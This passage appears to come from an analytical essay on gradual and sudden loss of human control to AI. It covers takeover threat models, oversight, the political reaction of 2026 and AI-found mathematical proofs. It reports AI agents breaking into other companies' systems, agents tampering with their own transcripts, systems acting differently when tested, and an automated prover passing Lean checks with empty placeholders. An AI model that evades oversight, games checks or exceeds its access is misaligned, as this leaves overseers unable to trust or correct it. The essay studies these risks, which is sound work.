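Loyalty is also harder to define when people's wishes change. After ten years of AI companionship and personalised entertainment, Maria may be happy to let others run things. An adviser that serves her present wishes has no reason to warn her, while one that kept trying to preserve her influence would be acting on wishes she no longer has. Aligning the adviser with Maria doesn't settle which wishes it should serve.

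Finally, Greenblatt's condition about cost is demanding. If a loyal system were 30 percent more expensive than one that merely pleased its users, many companies would buy the cheaper one, and competition would push the rest to follow. Cheap and reliable alignment would make a gradual loss of control much less likely and give people their best chance of organising against one, but it would not remove the conflicts of interest that make organising difficult.

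### Slow and sudden loss as one range

Another argument against counting two separate risks is that they differ only in degree. *Signals in the Noise* holds that loss of control varies in severity and over time. If so, a takeover in a weekend and a decline over thirty years could be the two ends of a continuous range.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to check this. The paper rates six possible catastrophes, including sudden and gradual loss of control, on seven dimensions:

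- intent: whether the harm comes from misuse or from an accident
- competency: whether AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether people or AI systems cause the harm
- polarity: whether one agent is responsible or many
- linearity: whether the cause leads straight to the harm or works through feedback and knock-on effects
- reach: whether the harm spreads to people who had no part in the activity
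- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect

Sudden and gradual loss get the same rating for reach and different ones for intent, entity, polarity and linearity. In the sudden case, a single capable AI system follows a direct path to catastrophe. In the gradual case, many people and AI systems interact, and their combined effects weaken society without anyone intending it. (Chin's text and summary table disagree about competency and order in the gradual case, so those two ratings can't carry much weight.)

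The seven dimensions do not include speed, even though both risks are named for it. The "intent" dimension separates misuse from accidents, so it does not cover whether an AI system seeks power. Speed and power-seeking need a separate table.

| | AI seeks power | AI does not seek power |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An AI system uses a decisive strategic advantage to seize control, as Bostrom feared | A government hands its decisions to AI within a week during a crisis |
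| Slow | An AI system spends ten years undermining its overseers | Institutions stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues); companies and armies can't do without AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) |

The possibilities do not fall on a single range from slow, harmless-looking systems to fast, hostile ones, because the top right and bottom left boxes are not empty. A government that prepared only for fast, hostile AI would therefore miss three of the four possibilities.

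Some scenarios also move from one box to another. Kasirzadeh's scenario begins at the bottom right, with harms that build up over years, and ends at the top right, with a collapse that no AI system sought. Christiano's second scenario moves up the left-hand column, because systems gather influence slowly and then fail suddenly. Whether such a loss counts as slow or sudden depends on which part of the process is being measured.

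Chin gives a real example, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An order to sell a large number of futures contracts set off a wave of selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. American share indices plunged, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, then recovered, all within half an hour. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years handing their work to the algorithms. It is a good precedent for a slow build-up with a sudden result, but a much weaker one for losing control permanently, because prices soon recovered and regulators then introduced new automatic halts to trading.

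People who use obedient AI to seize power for themselves don't fit either column of the table, although Chin's intent dimension includes them. The paper's historical parallel for a sudden loss is also a seizure of power by people, the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, but he could do little to stop the armed forces from turning against him, and seventeen years of dictatorship followed.

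The generals in Chile needed thousands of soldiers to obey them, and enough did, whereas too few obeyed the plotters in Moscow in 1991. So a plotter's need for people gives a society only a chance of stopping a coup.

### How slow dependence makes a seizure easier

A country is generally harder to seize when people can still run more of its institutions themselves. Suppose an AI system must gain control of the payment system, the power grid, the ministries and the army to take over, and an attack on each has a 50 percent chance of success while human staff can still run it by hand. If the outcomes of the attacks are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent.

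After twenty years of delegation, the staff have left or forgotten how to do the work, and each attack has a 90 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of taking all four institutions is now about 66 percent, although the attacker is no more capable than before. If all four have bought the same AI model, a trick that works on one may work on the rest, and the figure could approach 90 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how separate business decisions, none of which looks dangerous, can turn a hopeless attack into one that is likely to succeed.

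Gradual replacement would also end the protection that people have while an AI system needs human suppliers. But sudden and gradual loss still call for different remedies. For sudden loss, Chin relies mostly on early measures, such as halting development when a model nears dangerous abilities. Early measures are difficult for gradual loss because its cause is AI that is good at many kinds of work, which most people want. So the paper puts more weight on later measures, such as managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's economic needs are still met.

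### Jedlička's case that people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that all the feedback in their scenarios is reinforcing, so each harm leads to more harm. They leave out the strikes, mass movements, revolts and changes of direction that have accompanied disruptive technologies before.

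Adding resistance to the earlier sum for spreading losses shows how much is at stake. There, each point of influence that people lost in one system cost them *g* further points in the others. Suppose now that each lost point also provokes resistance that wins back *r* points. The total loss becomes

1/(1 − *g* + *r*), provided that *g* − *r* is between 0 and 1.

| *g* | *r* | Total loss from one initial point |
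|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 points |
| 1.2 | 0 | everything |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 5 points |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | everything |

Even moderate resistance can turn a total loss into a limited one, so a scenario that ignores it will be too pessimistic. But *r* is unlikely to stay the same, because strikes and tax revolts lose their force as institutions stop needing people. If *r* starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.1 as AI takes over more work, the same society moves from the fourth row of the table to the last, and resistance that would have succeeded a decade earlier might fail.

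Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues here. They do consider that voters might turn to the state for protection from the market, and they explain why this could leave people dependent on the state. As he notes, they also expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution. So they give reasons to think resistance would fail, but only briefly, and he is right that a forecast of humanity's whole future needs more.

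Jedlička's historical cases support both sides. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. These revolts show that people don't accept such changes passively. But Parliament made breaking textile machinery punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the machines spread anyway. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such resistance were often short-lived.

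His better example is the Hollywood writers, who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. But the strike worked because the studios had no other way to get good scripts, and a strike in 2036 might go differently if AI can write them by then.

Some people would side with AI instead of resisting it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", who defend AI because their wages or profits depend on it, facing a bloc of people who have lost their work or independence to it. People could also become loyalists out of affection. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which young children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers were away. Children who grow up with much more capable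 robots might later object strongly to switching them off, though others might come to resent machines that were always telling them what to do. The social reaction could therefore speed up the loss of influence as well as slow it down.

Countries will probably react differently, too. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of lost jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss, but a region that kept people in charge could show others how to do it, or help them recover. That region would have to stay rich and safe enough to hold out against neighbours who had handed more over to AI, and Jedlička says little about how it would do that.

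### The social singularity

Jedlička's most original idea is that expecting a technological singularity could itself cause a break in history. He calls this a social singularity. It happens when people act as though the technological threshold were already arriving or could not be stopped, and their response becomes powerful enough to change how AI develops, who uses it or who governs it. Neither protest alone nor a delay in regulation counts.

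He builds on the example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Belief that the singularity is inevitable could likewise bring it about, if it led investors and governments to pour money into AI. But people who believed that superintelligence was near might also ban it, and then it would never arrive.

The social break can therefore come before the technological one, or without it. In Jedlička's account, it depends on what people think AI is about to do. It doesn't require them to understand AI, since a mistaken belief would be enough. The moving-threshold view is instead about whether people can keep up with what AI does.

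Jedlička gives no way to tell in advance whether or when people will revolt, or whether they will win. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He partly admits this weakness, saying that his framework is not a complete predictive model and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Neither a calm decade nor a violent one would therefore count against his account. It is more useful as a correction to forecasts that leave out politics than as a forecast.

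### The political reaction of late 2026

An early test came in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, about 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

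On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place, and offenders would face up to 20 years in prison.

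The bill fits Jedlička's account in that its sponsors want to stop a technology before it arrives, but its supporters fit less well. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that they included employees of the leading AI companies. An OpenAI safety researcher said that people "shouldn't be playing such games", and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. These people earn their living from AI, so Jedlička's theory would place them among the loyalists. Material interest may predict people's loyalties less well than he supposes.

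Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December it had not become law. Even if it had passed, it would have dealt with gradual disempowerment only indirectly. The definition that mentions disempowerment covers a single system that can plan and carry it out, which describes a takeover. The human-level definition is broader and would keep the most general systems out of offices and ministries. But a company could still replace its accountants with one specialised system, its drivers with another and its call-centre staff with a third, none of which came close to general human ability. The sponsors' summary includes no limit on how much of an organisation's work AI may do.

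On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws but not what they would contain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

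The companies also promised to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". According to The Straits Times, the auditors are to assess whether AI works as its designers intended. This is what Greenblatt meant by alignment, and it is useful protection against a repeat of the summer's break-ins. But it doesn't address systems that replace people while working as intended, so an AI system that did the work of 5,000 civil servants as designed would pass the audit.

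The accord did lead the administration's AI task force and the companies to set deadlines, on 3 December, for four of its main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the agreement as "nonbinding", but the deadlines are public, so a company that misses one will at least be expected to explain why. The companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, are to hire outside auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

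In other ways the government went faster. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for a rapid expansion of data centres and launched America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services. He also ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Renaming the technology might count as acting as though the threshold had arrived, but Jedlička's social singularity also requires a change of course. By early December there was little sign of one apart from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

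These events support Jedlička's claim that society pushes back, and also Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI companies' wealth gives them ways to influence the government that might restrain them. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman attended the White House meeting, and few voters who favour slowing AI development can expect similar access. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. The Straits Times reports the donation but gives no evidence that it affected the accord, and Trump's resistance to regulation put him at odds with several AI executives who wanted more government oversight.

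The hacking incidents that people reacted to were sudden and had identifiable victims. The accord addresses those incidents directly, but neither it nor the sponsors' summary of the bill includes any measure to preserve people's influence as AI takes over their work. This is what one would expect if slow losses cause less alarm than accidents, and it weakens the hope that people would resist a gradual loss just because they had resisted something more visible.

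Opposition to data centres may be an exception. Communities across the United States have objected to them because of electricity demand, utility costs and other local effects, and their opposition worried Republicans before the November elections. A town that blocks a data centre because it fears higher bills is not responding to an expected singularity, so its refusal falls outside Jedlička's definition. But AI companies need the computing power, and enough refusals could slow them more than anything Congress or the White House did that autumn.

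## Whether people can control what they do not understand

A town can block a data centre even if nobody on its council knows how a language model works. If people can generally control things they don't understand, a threshold set by the limits of human understanding would not mark a real loss of control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early argument that understanding does matter for control.

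### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that people will always control their machines because a machine can produce only what they put into it. His best evidence was a checkers program that used a record of its past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

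Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build. But he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would come too late, much as a driver can see a wall and hit it before he can react. He concluded that understanding should develop "pari passu", or in step, with the machine's performance.

He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Suppose it makes 20,000 unwanted bottles a day. After six months the owner has about 3.6 million of them, but if he had found out after a week he would have had 140,000. The damage is

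rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop),

so a factory ten times as fast does the same damage in a tenth of the time. The owner could have saved himself with a weekly stock report, without learning anything about the machinery. An engineer who understood every motor in the building but never looked in the warehouse would have gone bankrupt too.

In Wiener's medical example, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand, because he doesn't get prompt information about his body's position. Other people can stand without knowing any anatomy. Both examples show that controlling a machine requires timely knowledge of what it is doing, which is different from knowing how it works.

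Wiener had a better argument for the deeper kind of understanding. He imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by the rules and destroy the country. A stock report is no help here because there may be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. People have to foresee such a mistake, and for that they need to know something about how the machine reaches its decisions. Wiener thought that automatic programming took much of this knowledge away from designers and operators.

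He expected the human brain to remain superior at some level for a long time, though that level "may shift upwards and upwards". This resembles the moving threshold, but it compares the abilities of people and machines. His levels ran from the tactics of a game to its strategy and then to the reasons for choosing that strategy. People might therefore stop understanding individual moves while still deciding what the machine should try to achieve.

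### How people control doctors, firms and engines

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, which doesn't mention understanding. One of their examples is a truck driver who did not design his brakes but can check them, use them and report them to maintenance if they fail. His employer gets parcels delivered by setting routes and schedules, without steering the truck. Chin and colleagues think organisations often exert control indirectly like this, through constraints and incentives.

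Some social theorists object that people can't command a complex system from outside and can only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these theorists recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, are very close to control. The reply is fair, since a central bank can't order millions of shoppers to spend less, but it can raise interest rates and see whether spending falls.

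Control still requires some understanding. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and must have the power to do so. An organisation that gives someone responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control.

A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can protect herself in several ways, but these work only under certain conditions, and AI changes some of those conditions.

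| Check | Why it works on a surgeon | What changes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Next year's operations will resemble last year's | New versions arrive often, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Second opinion | Doctors with different training are less likely to make the same mistake | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes |
| Rewards and penalties | He wants to keep his income and his licence | They act mainly on the companies that make or use the system |
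| Watching results | The patient recovers or she doesn't | Little changes if people can see the results themselves, but much does if the AI also writes the reports |
| Power to stop | She can refuse, and another surgeon can take over | It works only while people have another way to get the work done |

Suppose each of two doctors misses one tumour in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same AI model may miss the same tumours, in which case the second opinion adds nothing. A second model from another company helps only to the extent that the two models fail in different ways.

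Checks that work on an engine may fail on an AI agent that pursues goals, because track records and reports are useful only if the system can't influence them. Many AI systems, like engines, don't try to pass their inspections, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people who approve an agent's actions help only if they can see for themselves what it is doing. Someone who approves each step based on the agent's own summary is mostly checking whether the summary sounds reasonable.

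In nearly all these cases, somebody understands the thing being controlled. The patient relies on other surgeons to judge her surgeon, and the truck driver relies on mechanics. As on the airliner, control and understanding belong to different people, but that doesn't show that people could keep control if nobody understood.

General anaesthesia shows that people can control something they don't fully understand. Doctors have used it since the 1840s, and scientists still can't fully explain how it makes people unconscious. But anaesthetists know from an enormous number of operations what each dose will do, they monitor the patient's breathing throughout, and the patient normally wakes up when they stop the drug. Long experience under stable conditions, quick feedback and the ability to reverse the effect can therefore replace a good deal of theory. People have less experience with an AI system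 that is six months old and working on a new kind of task, and whether they get quick feedback or can reverse its effects depends on the task.

Separate layers of oversight can help, but they work at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can immediately correct its report on a single patient. Developers who track its accuracy across many patients may find a slow decline that no single scan reveals, and a compliance officer can then demand that they retrain it. By then, some patients may already have been misdiagnosed, which is the same problem of delay that Wiener described.

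### The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Mathematics is a good test of the link between understanding and control, because people can know for certain that a statement is true without understanding why. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with one-unit spacing, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance. Each pair contains two points, so the grid has almost 2*n* such pairs.

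A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, points five steps apart are one unit apart. Because 3² + 4² = 5², so are points separated by three steps in one direction and four in the other. Each interior point now has 12 partners, which makes almost 6*n* pairs. Erdős extended this idea to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed number *ε* above zero, however small, he expected the count to stay below *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* was large enough. The best proven upper bound was much higher, at roughly *n*^(4/3).

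In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. People then improved the writing with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The model generalised Erdős's grid, in which each point can stand for a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. It replaced this number system with an endless sequence of richer ones, whose numbers form grids in more and more dimensions. These systems contain many numbers of size exactly 1, if fractions with a fixed denominator are allowed. Adding any of them to a point gives another point one unit away, and the two stay one unit apart when the grid is projected onto the plane. The hard part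 is keeping the grids from becoming too sparse as the dimensions increase, which the model did with class field towers, which number theorists had developed for other purposes.

The improvement is tiny. In the mathematicians' version, *ε* is about 6 × 10^(−38), so *n* would need roughly 5 × 10^36 digits before the extra factor *n*^*ε* reached 2. But Erdős's conjecture covered every *ε* above zero, so one exception refutes it. Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. Nobody yet knows where the true exponent lies between 1.014114 and 4/3.

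The companion paper gives several reasons why people had missed the construction. Most experts believed the conjecture, while Arul Shankar found that the model had spent most of its reasoning trying to refute it. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered number systems of increasing size, but found them "very scary" to work with. Sawin explained that the natural method gives Erdős's old bound again in any single number system, however rich, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better.

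### What the mathematicians added

The nine mathematicians cut the proof to a few pages. Sawin found that the proof needed only one prime number, where the model had used many, and the group found a stronger result in the literature that made part of the model's argument unnecessary. They also identified the earlier work that the proof drew on, which Melanie Matchett Wood said the model's paper had not properly cited.

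Sawin then asked whether the method would solve two related problems, the number of different distances among points in a plane and the unit distance problem in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both. This shows what understanding adds to a correct answer, since someone who knew only that the conjecture was false would have no idea where else the method might work.

Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

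Specialists could follow the proof without much difficulty, though it had been hard to find. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, soon convinced himself that it was correct. Wood thought a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. So in this case AI surpassed people at discovery, but specialists could understand what it found. Timothy Gowers, who lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, would still have recommended it to a leading journal, relying on colleagues who did understand it.

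Checking may not always be this easy. Victor Wang observed that it went smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not ready for this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

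### What a checked proof guarantees

Proof-checking software can avoid some of these problems. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write out a proof in full, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof. This version assumes two earlier theorems without proving them, and people compared their statements with the original sources by hand. A separate version by the system Aleph Prover has about 33,000 lines and relies on the same two theorems.

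If the proof checker's kernel works properly, a checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. A checked proof from a deceptive AI system would be as reliable as one from an honest student, even if no human could follow it. In this respect, people can control the quality of work they don't understand, and they can do so more securely than a patient can control the quality of surgery.

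The guarantee doesn't cover whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone translating the unit distance problem defines "*n* points" as a list of *n* positions and forgets to rule out repeats. Then half the points can sit in one place and the other half one unit away, which gives *n*²/4 pairs at unit distance. Lean would accept this as a disproof of the conjecture as written. A mathematician would see at once that something was wrong, because *n*²/4 is far above the proven upper bound of about *n*^(4/3). Catching the error takes an understanding of the subject, because checking the steps would not reveal it.

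*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports a real failure of a similar kind. A research team set an automated system to formalise the Erdős disproof, but Lean's library lacked some of the necessary number theory. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Park argues more generally that a valid proof may rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Wiener had similarly argued that when machines act too fast for people to interrupt, people have to be sure beforehand that they have given the machine the purpose they really want.

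Park still recommends that AI systems put the claims behind important decisions into a form that software can check. That would work well for a claim such as "this program never reads another user's files". For "this lending policy is fair", someone first has to choose a definition of fairness, and the software can't check whether that definition is a good one.

### When understanding is the goal

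*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems, but say that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

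The proxy used to work because people could hardly solve a famous problem without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has separated out the new ideas or written them up properly. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage the subject. They also point out that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills, which a solution from an AI system doesn't do.

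Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces.

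He is right that a field can share its understanding in this way. But people wrote the classification, so at least one person understood each part when it was new. An AI-written proof of the same length might start with nobody who understands any part of it. A group could still work through it, as nine people did with the unit distance proof, but only if its members had the time and a reason to. The medallists complain that the race to announce results takes away both.

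Whether mathematicians are losing control also depends on this dispute. Chin and colleagues use mathematics as an example, and infer from mathematicians' behaviour that one of the field's goals is to discover truths. If that is the main goal, AI and Lean give mathematicians more control than they have ever had. If the main goal is understanding, as the medallists say, proving a theorem that nobody understands doesn't achieve it, even if the proof is certain.

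Outside mathematics, too, how much people need to understand depends on their goals. Someone who wants to be healthy can leave the understanding to her doctor, but citizens who want to govern themselves can't leave it all to an AI system, however good its decisions are, because making those decisions is part of what they want. For goals like these, losing understanding is itself a loss of control. For most other goals, that loss matters only if it stops people from noticing or correcting failures.

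### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Doctors can't put off treating a brain bleed the way mathematicians can put off checking a doubtful proof. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold for overseeing AI in such work, which is the least understanding of a task that someone in a particular role needs to keep overseeing it meaningfully with AI assistance. Below this threshold is what they call "empty oversight", in which a person still approves decisions but can no longer judge them.

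To stay above the threshold, the overseer must be able to find errors in plausible-sounding answers and reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer when something goes wrong, even under time pressure. She must also be able to recognise when the task has gone beyond what she or the system can safely handle, and then stop it or call for help. Lin and colleagues say that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another.

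Understanding work well enough to control it is less demanding than doing it by hand. A software developer doesn't need to remember the exact syntax of a programming language, but she must know what the program should always do and how it might fail. A doctor who uses AI to reach a diagnosis must be able to list the other possible causes and notice when the evidence contradicts the one the AI suggests.

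Lin and colleagues argue that people can fall below the threshold without realising it, because the AI makes up for what they have forgotten as long as conditions are normal. They think oversight often collapses suddenly, but they report no measurements to show this, and the need for all three abilities does not imply it. If an operator has an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding at each, she will succeed at all three 73 percent of the time. If each chance falls to 70 percent, she will succeed at all three 34 percent of the time. Her oversight becomes much less reliable, but there is no point at which it suddenly fails.

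When there is a deadline, though, a steady decline in skill can produce a sudden failure. Suppose an operator has 15 minutes after an alarm to prevent irreversible damage, and with regular practice she needs eight minutes to work out what has happened. If she then gets a minute slower every month, she will still be in time after seven months but too late after eight.

If a faster system leaves her only ten minutes, she will be too late after three months. The understanding she needs therefore depends partly on the machine's speed, so this threshold moves when AI improves, even if her skills stay the same. Lin and colleagues' proposal works best when combined with Wiener's point about time. It also suggests slowing the system down or having it stop safely by itself when an alarm sounds.

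### Whether anyone can measure it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check this. An inspector could go through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set period and see whether they catch its errors and overrule it correctly.

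The checklist takes less effort, but someone below the threshold could pass it. Lin and colleagues favour tests without AI assistance, such as asking a doctor to review patient records that contain deliberate errors, or a developer to diagnose a planted bug. The tests have to be unaided because they are meant to show what people could do if the AI were wrong or unavailable.

Such tests can measure a lot, but not very precisely. If a doctor finds 16 of 20 planted errors, her estimated success rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Narrowing this to five points either way would take roughly 250 planted errors, more than a busy hospital could regularly give each doctor. The test must also count false alarms, since a doctor who rejected every record would catch every error. The results also can't show where to set the pass mark, because that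 depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader assessment for people who decide whether to use an advanced AI system. A decision-maker would have to show that she can explain the case for the system's safety, reason about it, challenge it, revise it, and predict what would happen in new situations. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. This list is a good idea because it separates harmless ignorance, such as a pilot's ignorance of turbine blades, from ignorance that would stop the decision-maker from noticing a danger.

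Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that is considering whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. They devised tests for the company's decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether people who pass them would make better decisions.

If people fail, Lin and colleagues say the organisation should redesign the system, narrow what it asks of the human overseer or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it out. Otherwise the overseer is there mainly to take the blame. This seems right, though it assumes the organisation can find someone else who understands the system well enough.

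All these tests also require a way to tell whether a planted error is really an error, or whether a prediction about the system is correct. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is valid, and in medicine, the patient's recovery may eventually show whether a diagnosis was right. But if an AI system recommends a twenty-year economic plan that no economist can follow, nobody can work out the right answers in advance, and the results will come too late to help the people who had to approve it. The threshold is therefore easiest to measure while experts still understand the work.

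## Whether human understanding is growing or shrinking

People can fall below the level of understanding they need because their own skills decline, or because AI gives them more to understand. In the earlier worked example, AI capability passed human understanding in under three years when understanding was shrinking, but took nine years when understanding doubled every eighteen months. Anyone who argues that the threshold moves therefore needs to know whether understanding is growing or shrinking.

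Different kinds of human understanding may be growing or shrinking at the same time. A young radiologist's ability to read a scan without help is an individual skill. Knowing what a faint shadow on the lung usually means is expert knowledge, which survives as long as enough specialists have it and can teach it. A hospital also needs institutional knowledge of its own systems, such as why someone changed the scanner's settings two years ago. It can lose this knowledge when the technician who made the change retires, even if it still employs excellent doctors. Most of the evidence about AI comes from programming, essays and board games, where researchers can easily score the results.

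### Learning with AI

The best evidence that AI can hold back individual skill is a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Half the programmers could consult a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions, and the other half worked without it. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind them.

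The people with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those who worked alone, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent.) If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who worked alone would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70 percent of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so it is much clearer that AI reduced learning in this study than how large the reduction was.

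AI users weren't significantly faster on average either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging. People who worked alone ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how Trio fails. The debugging gap is worrying because anyone who supervises AI-written code has to find faults in it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted most of them into six groups.

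| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
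| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

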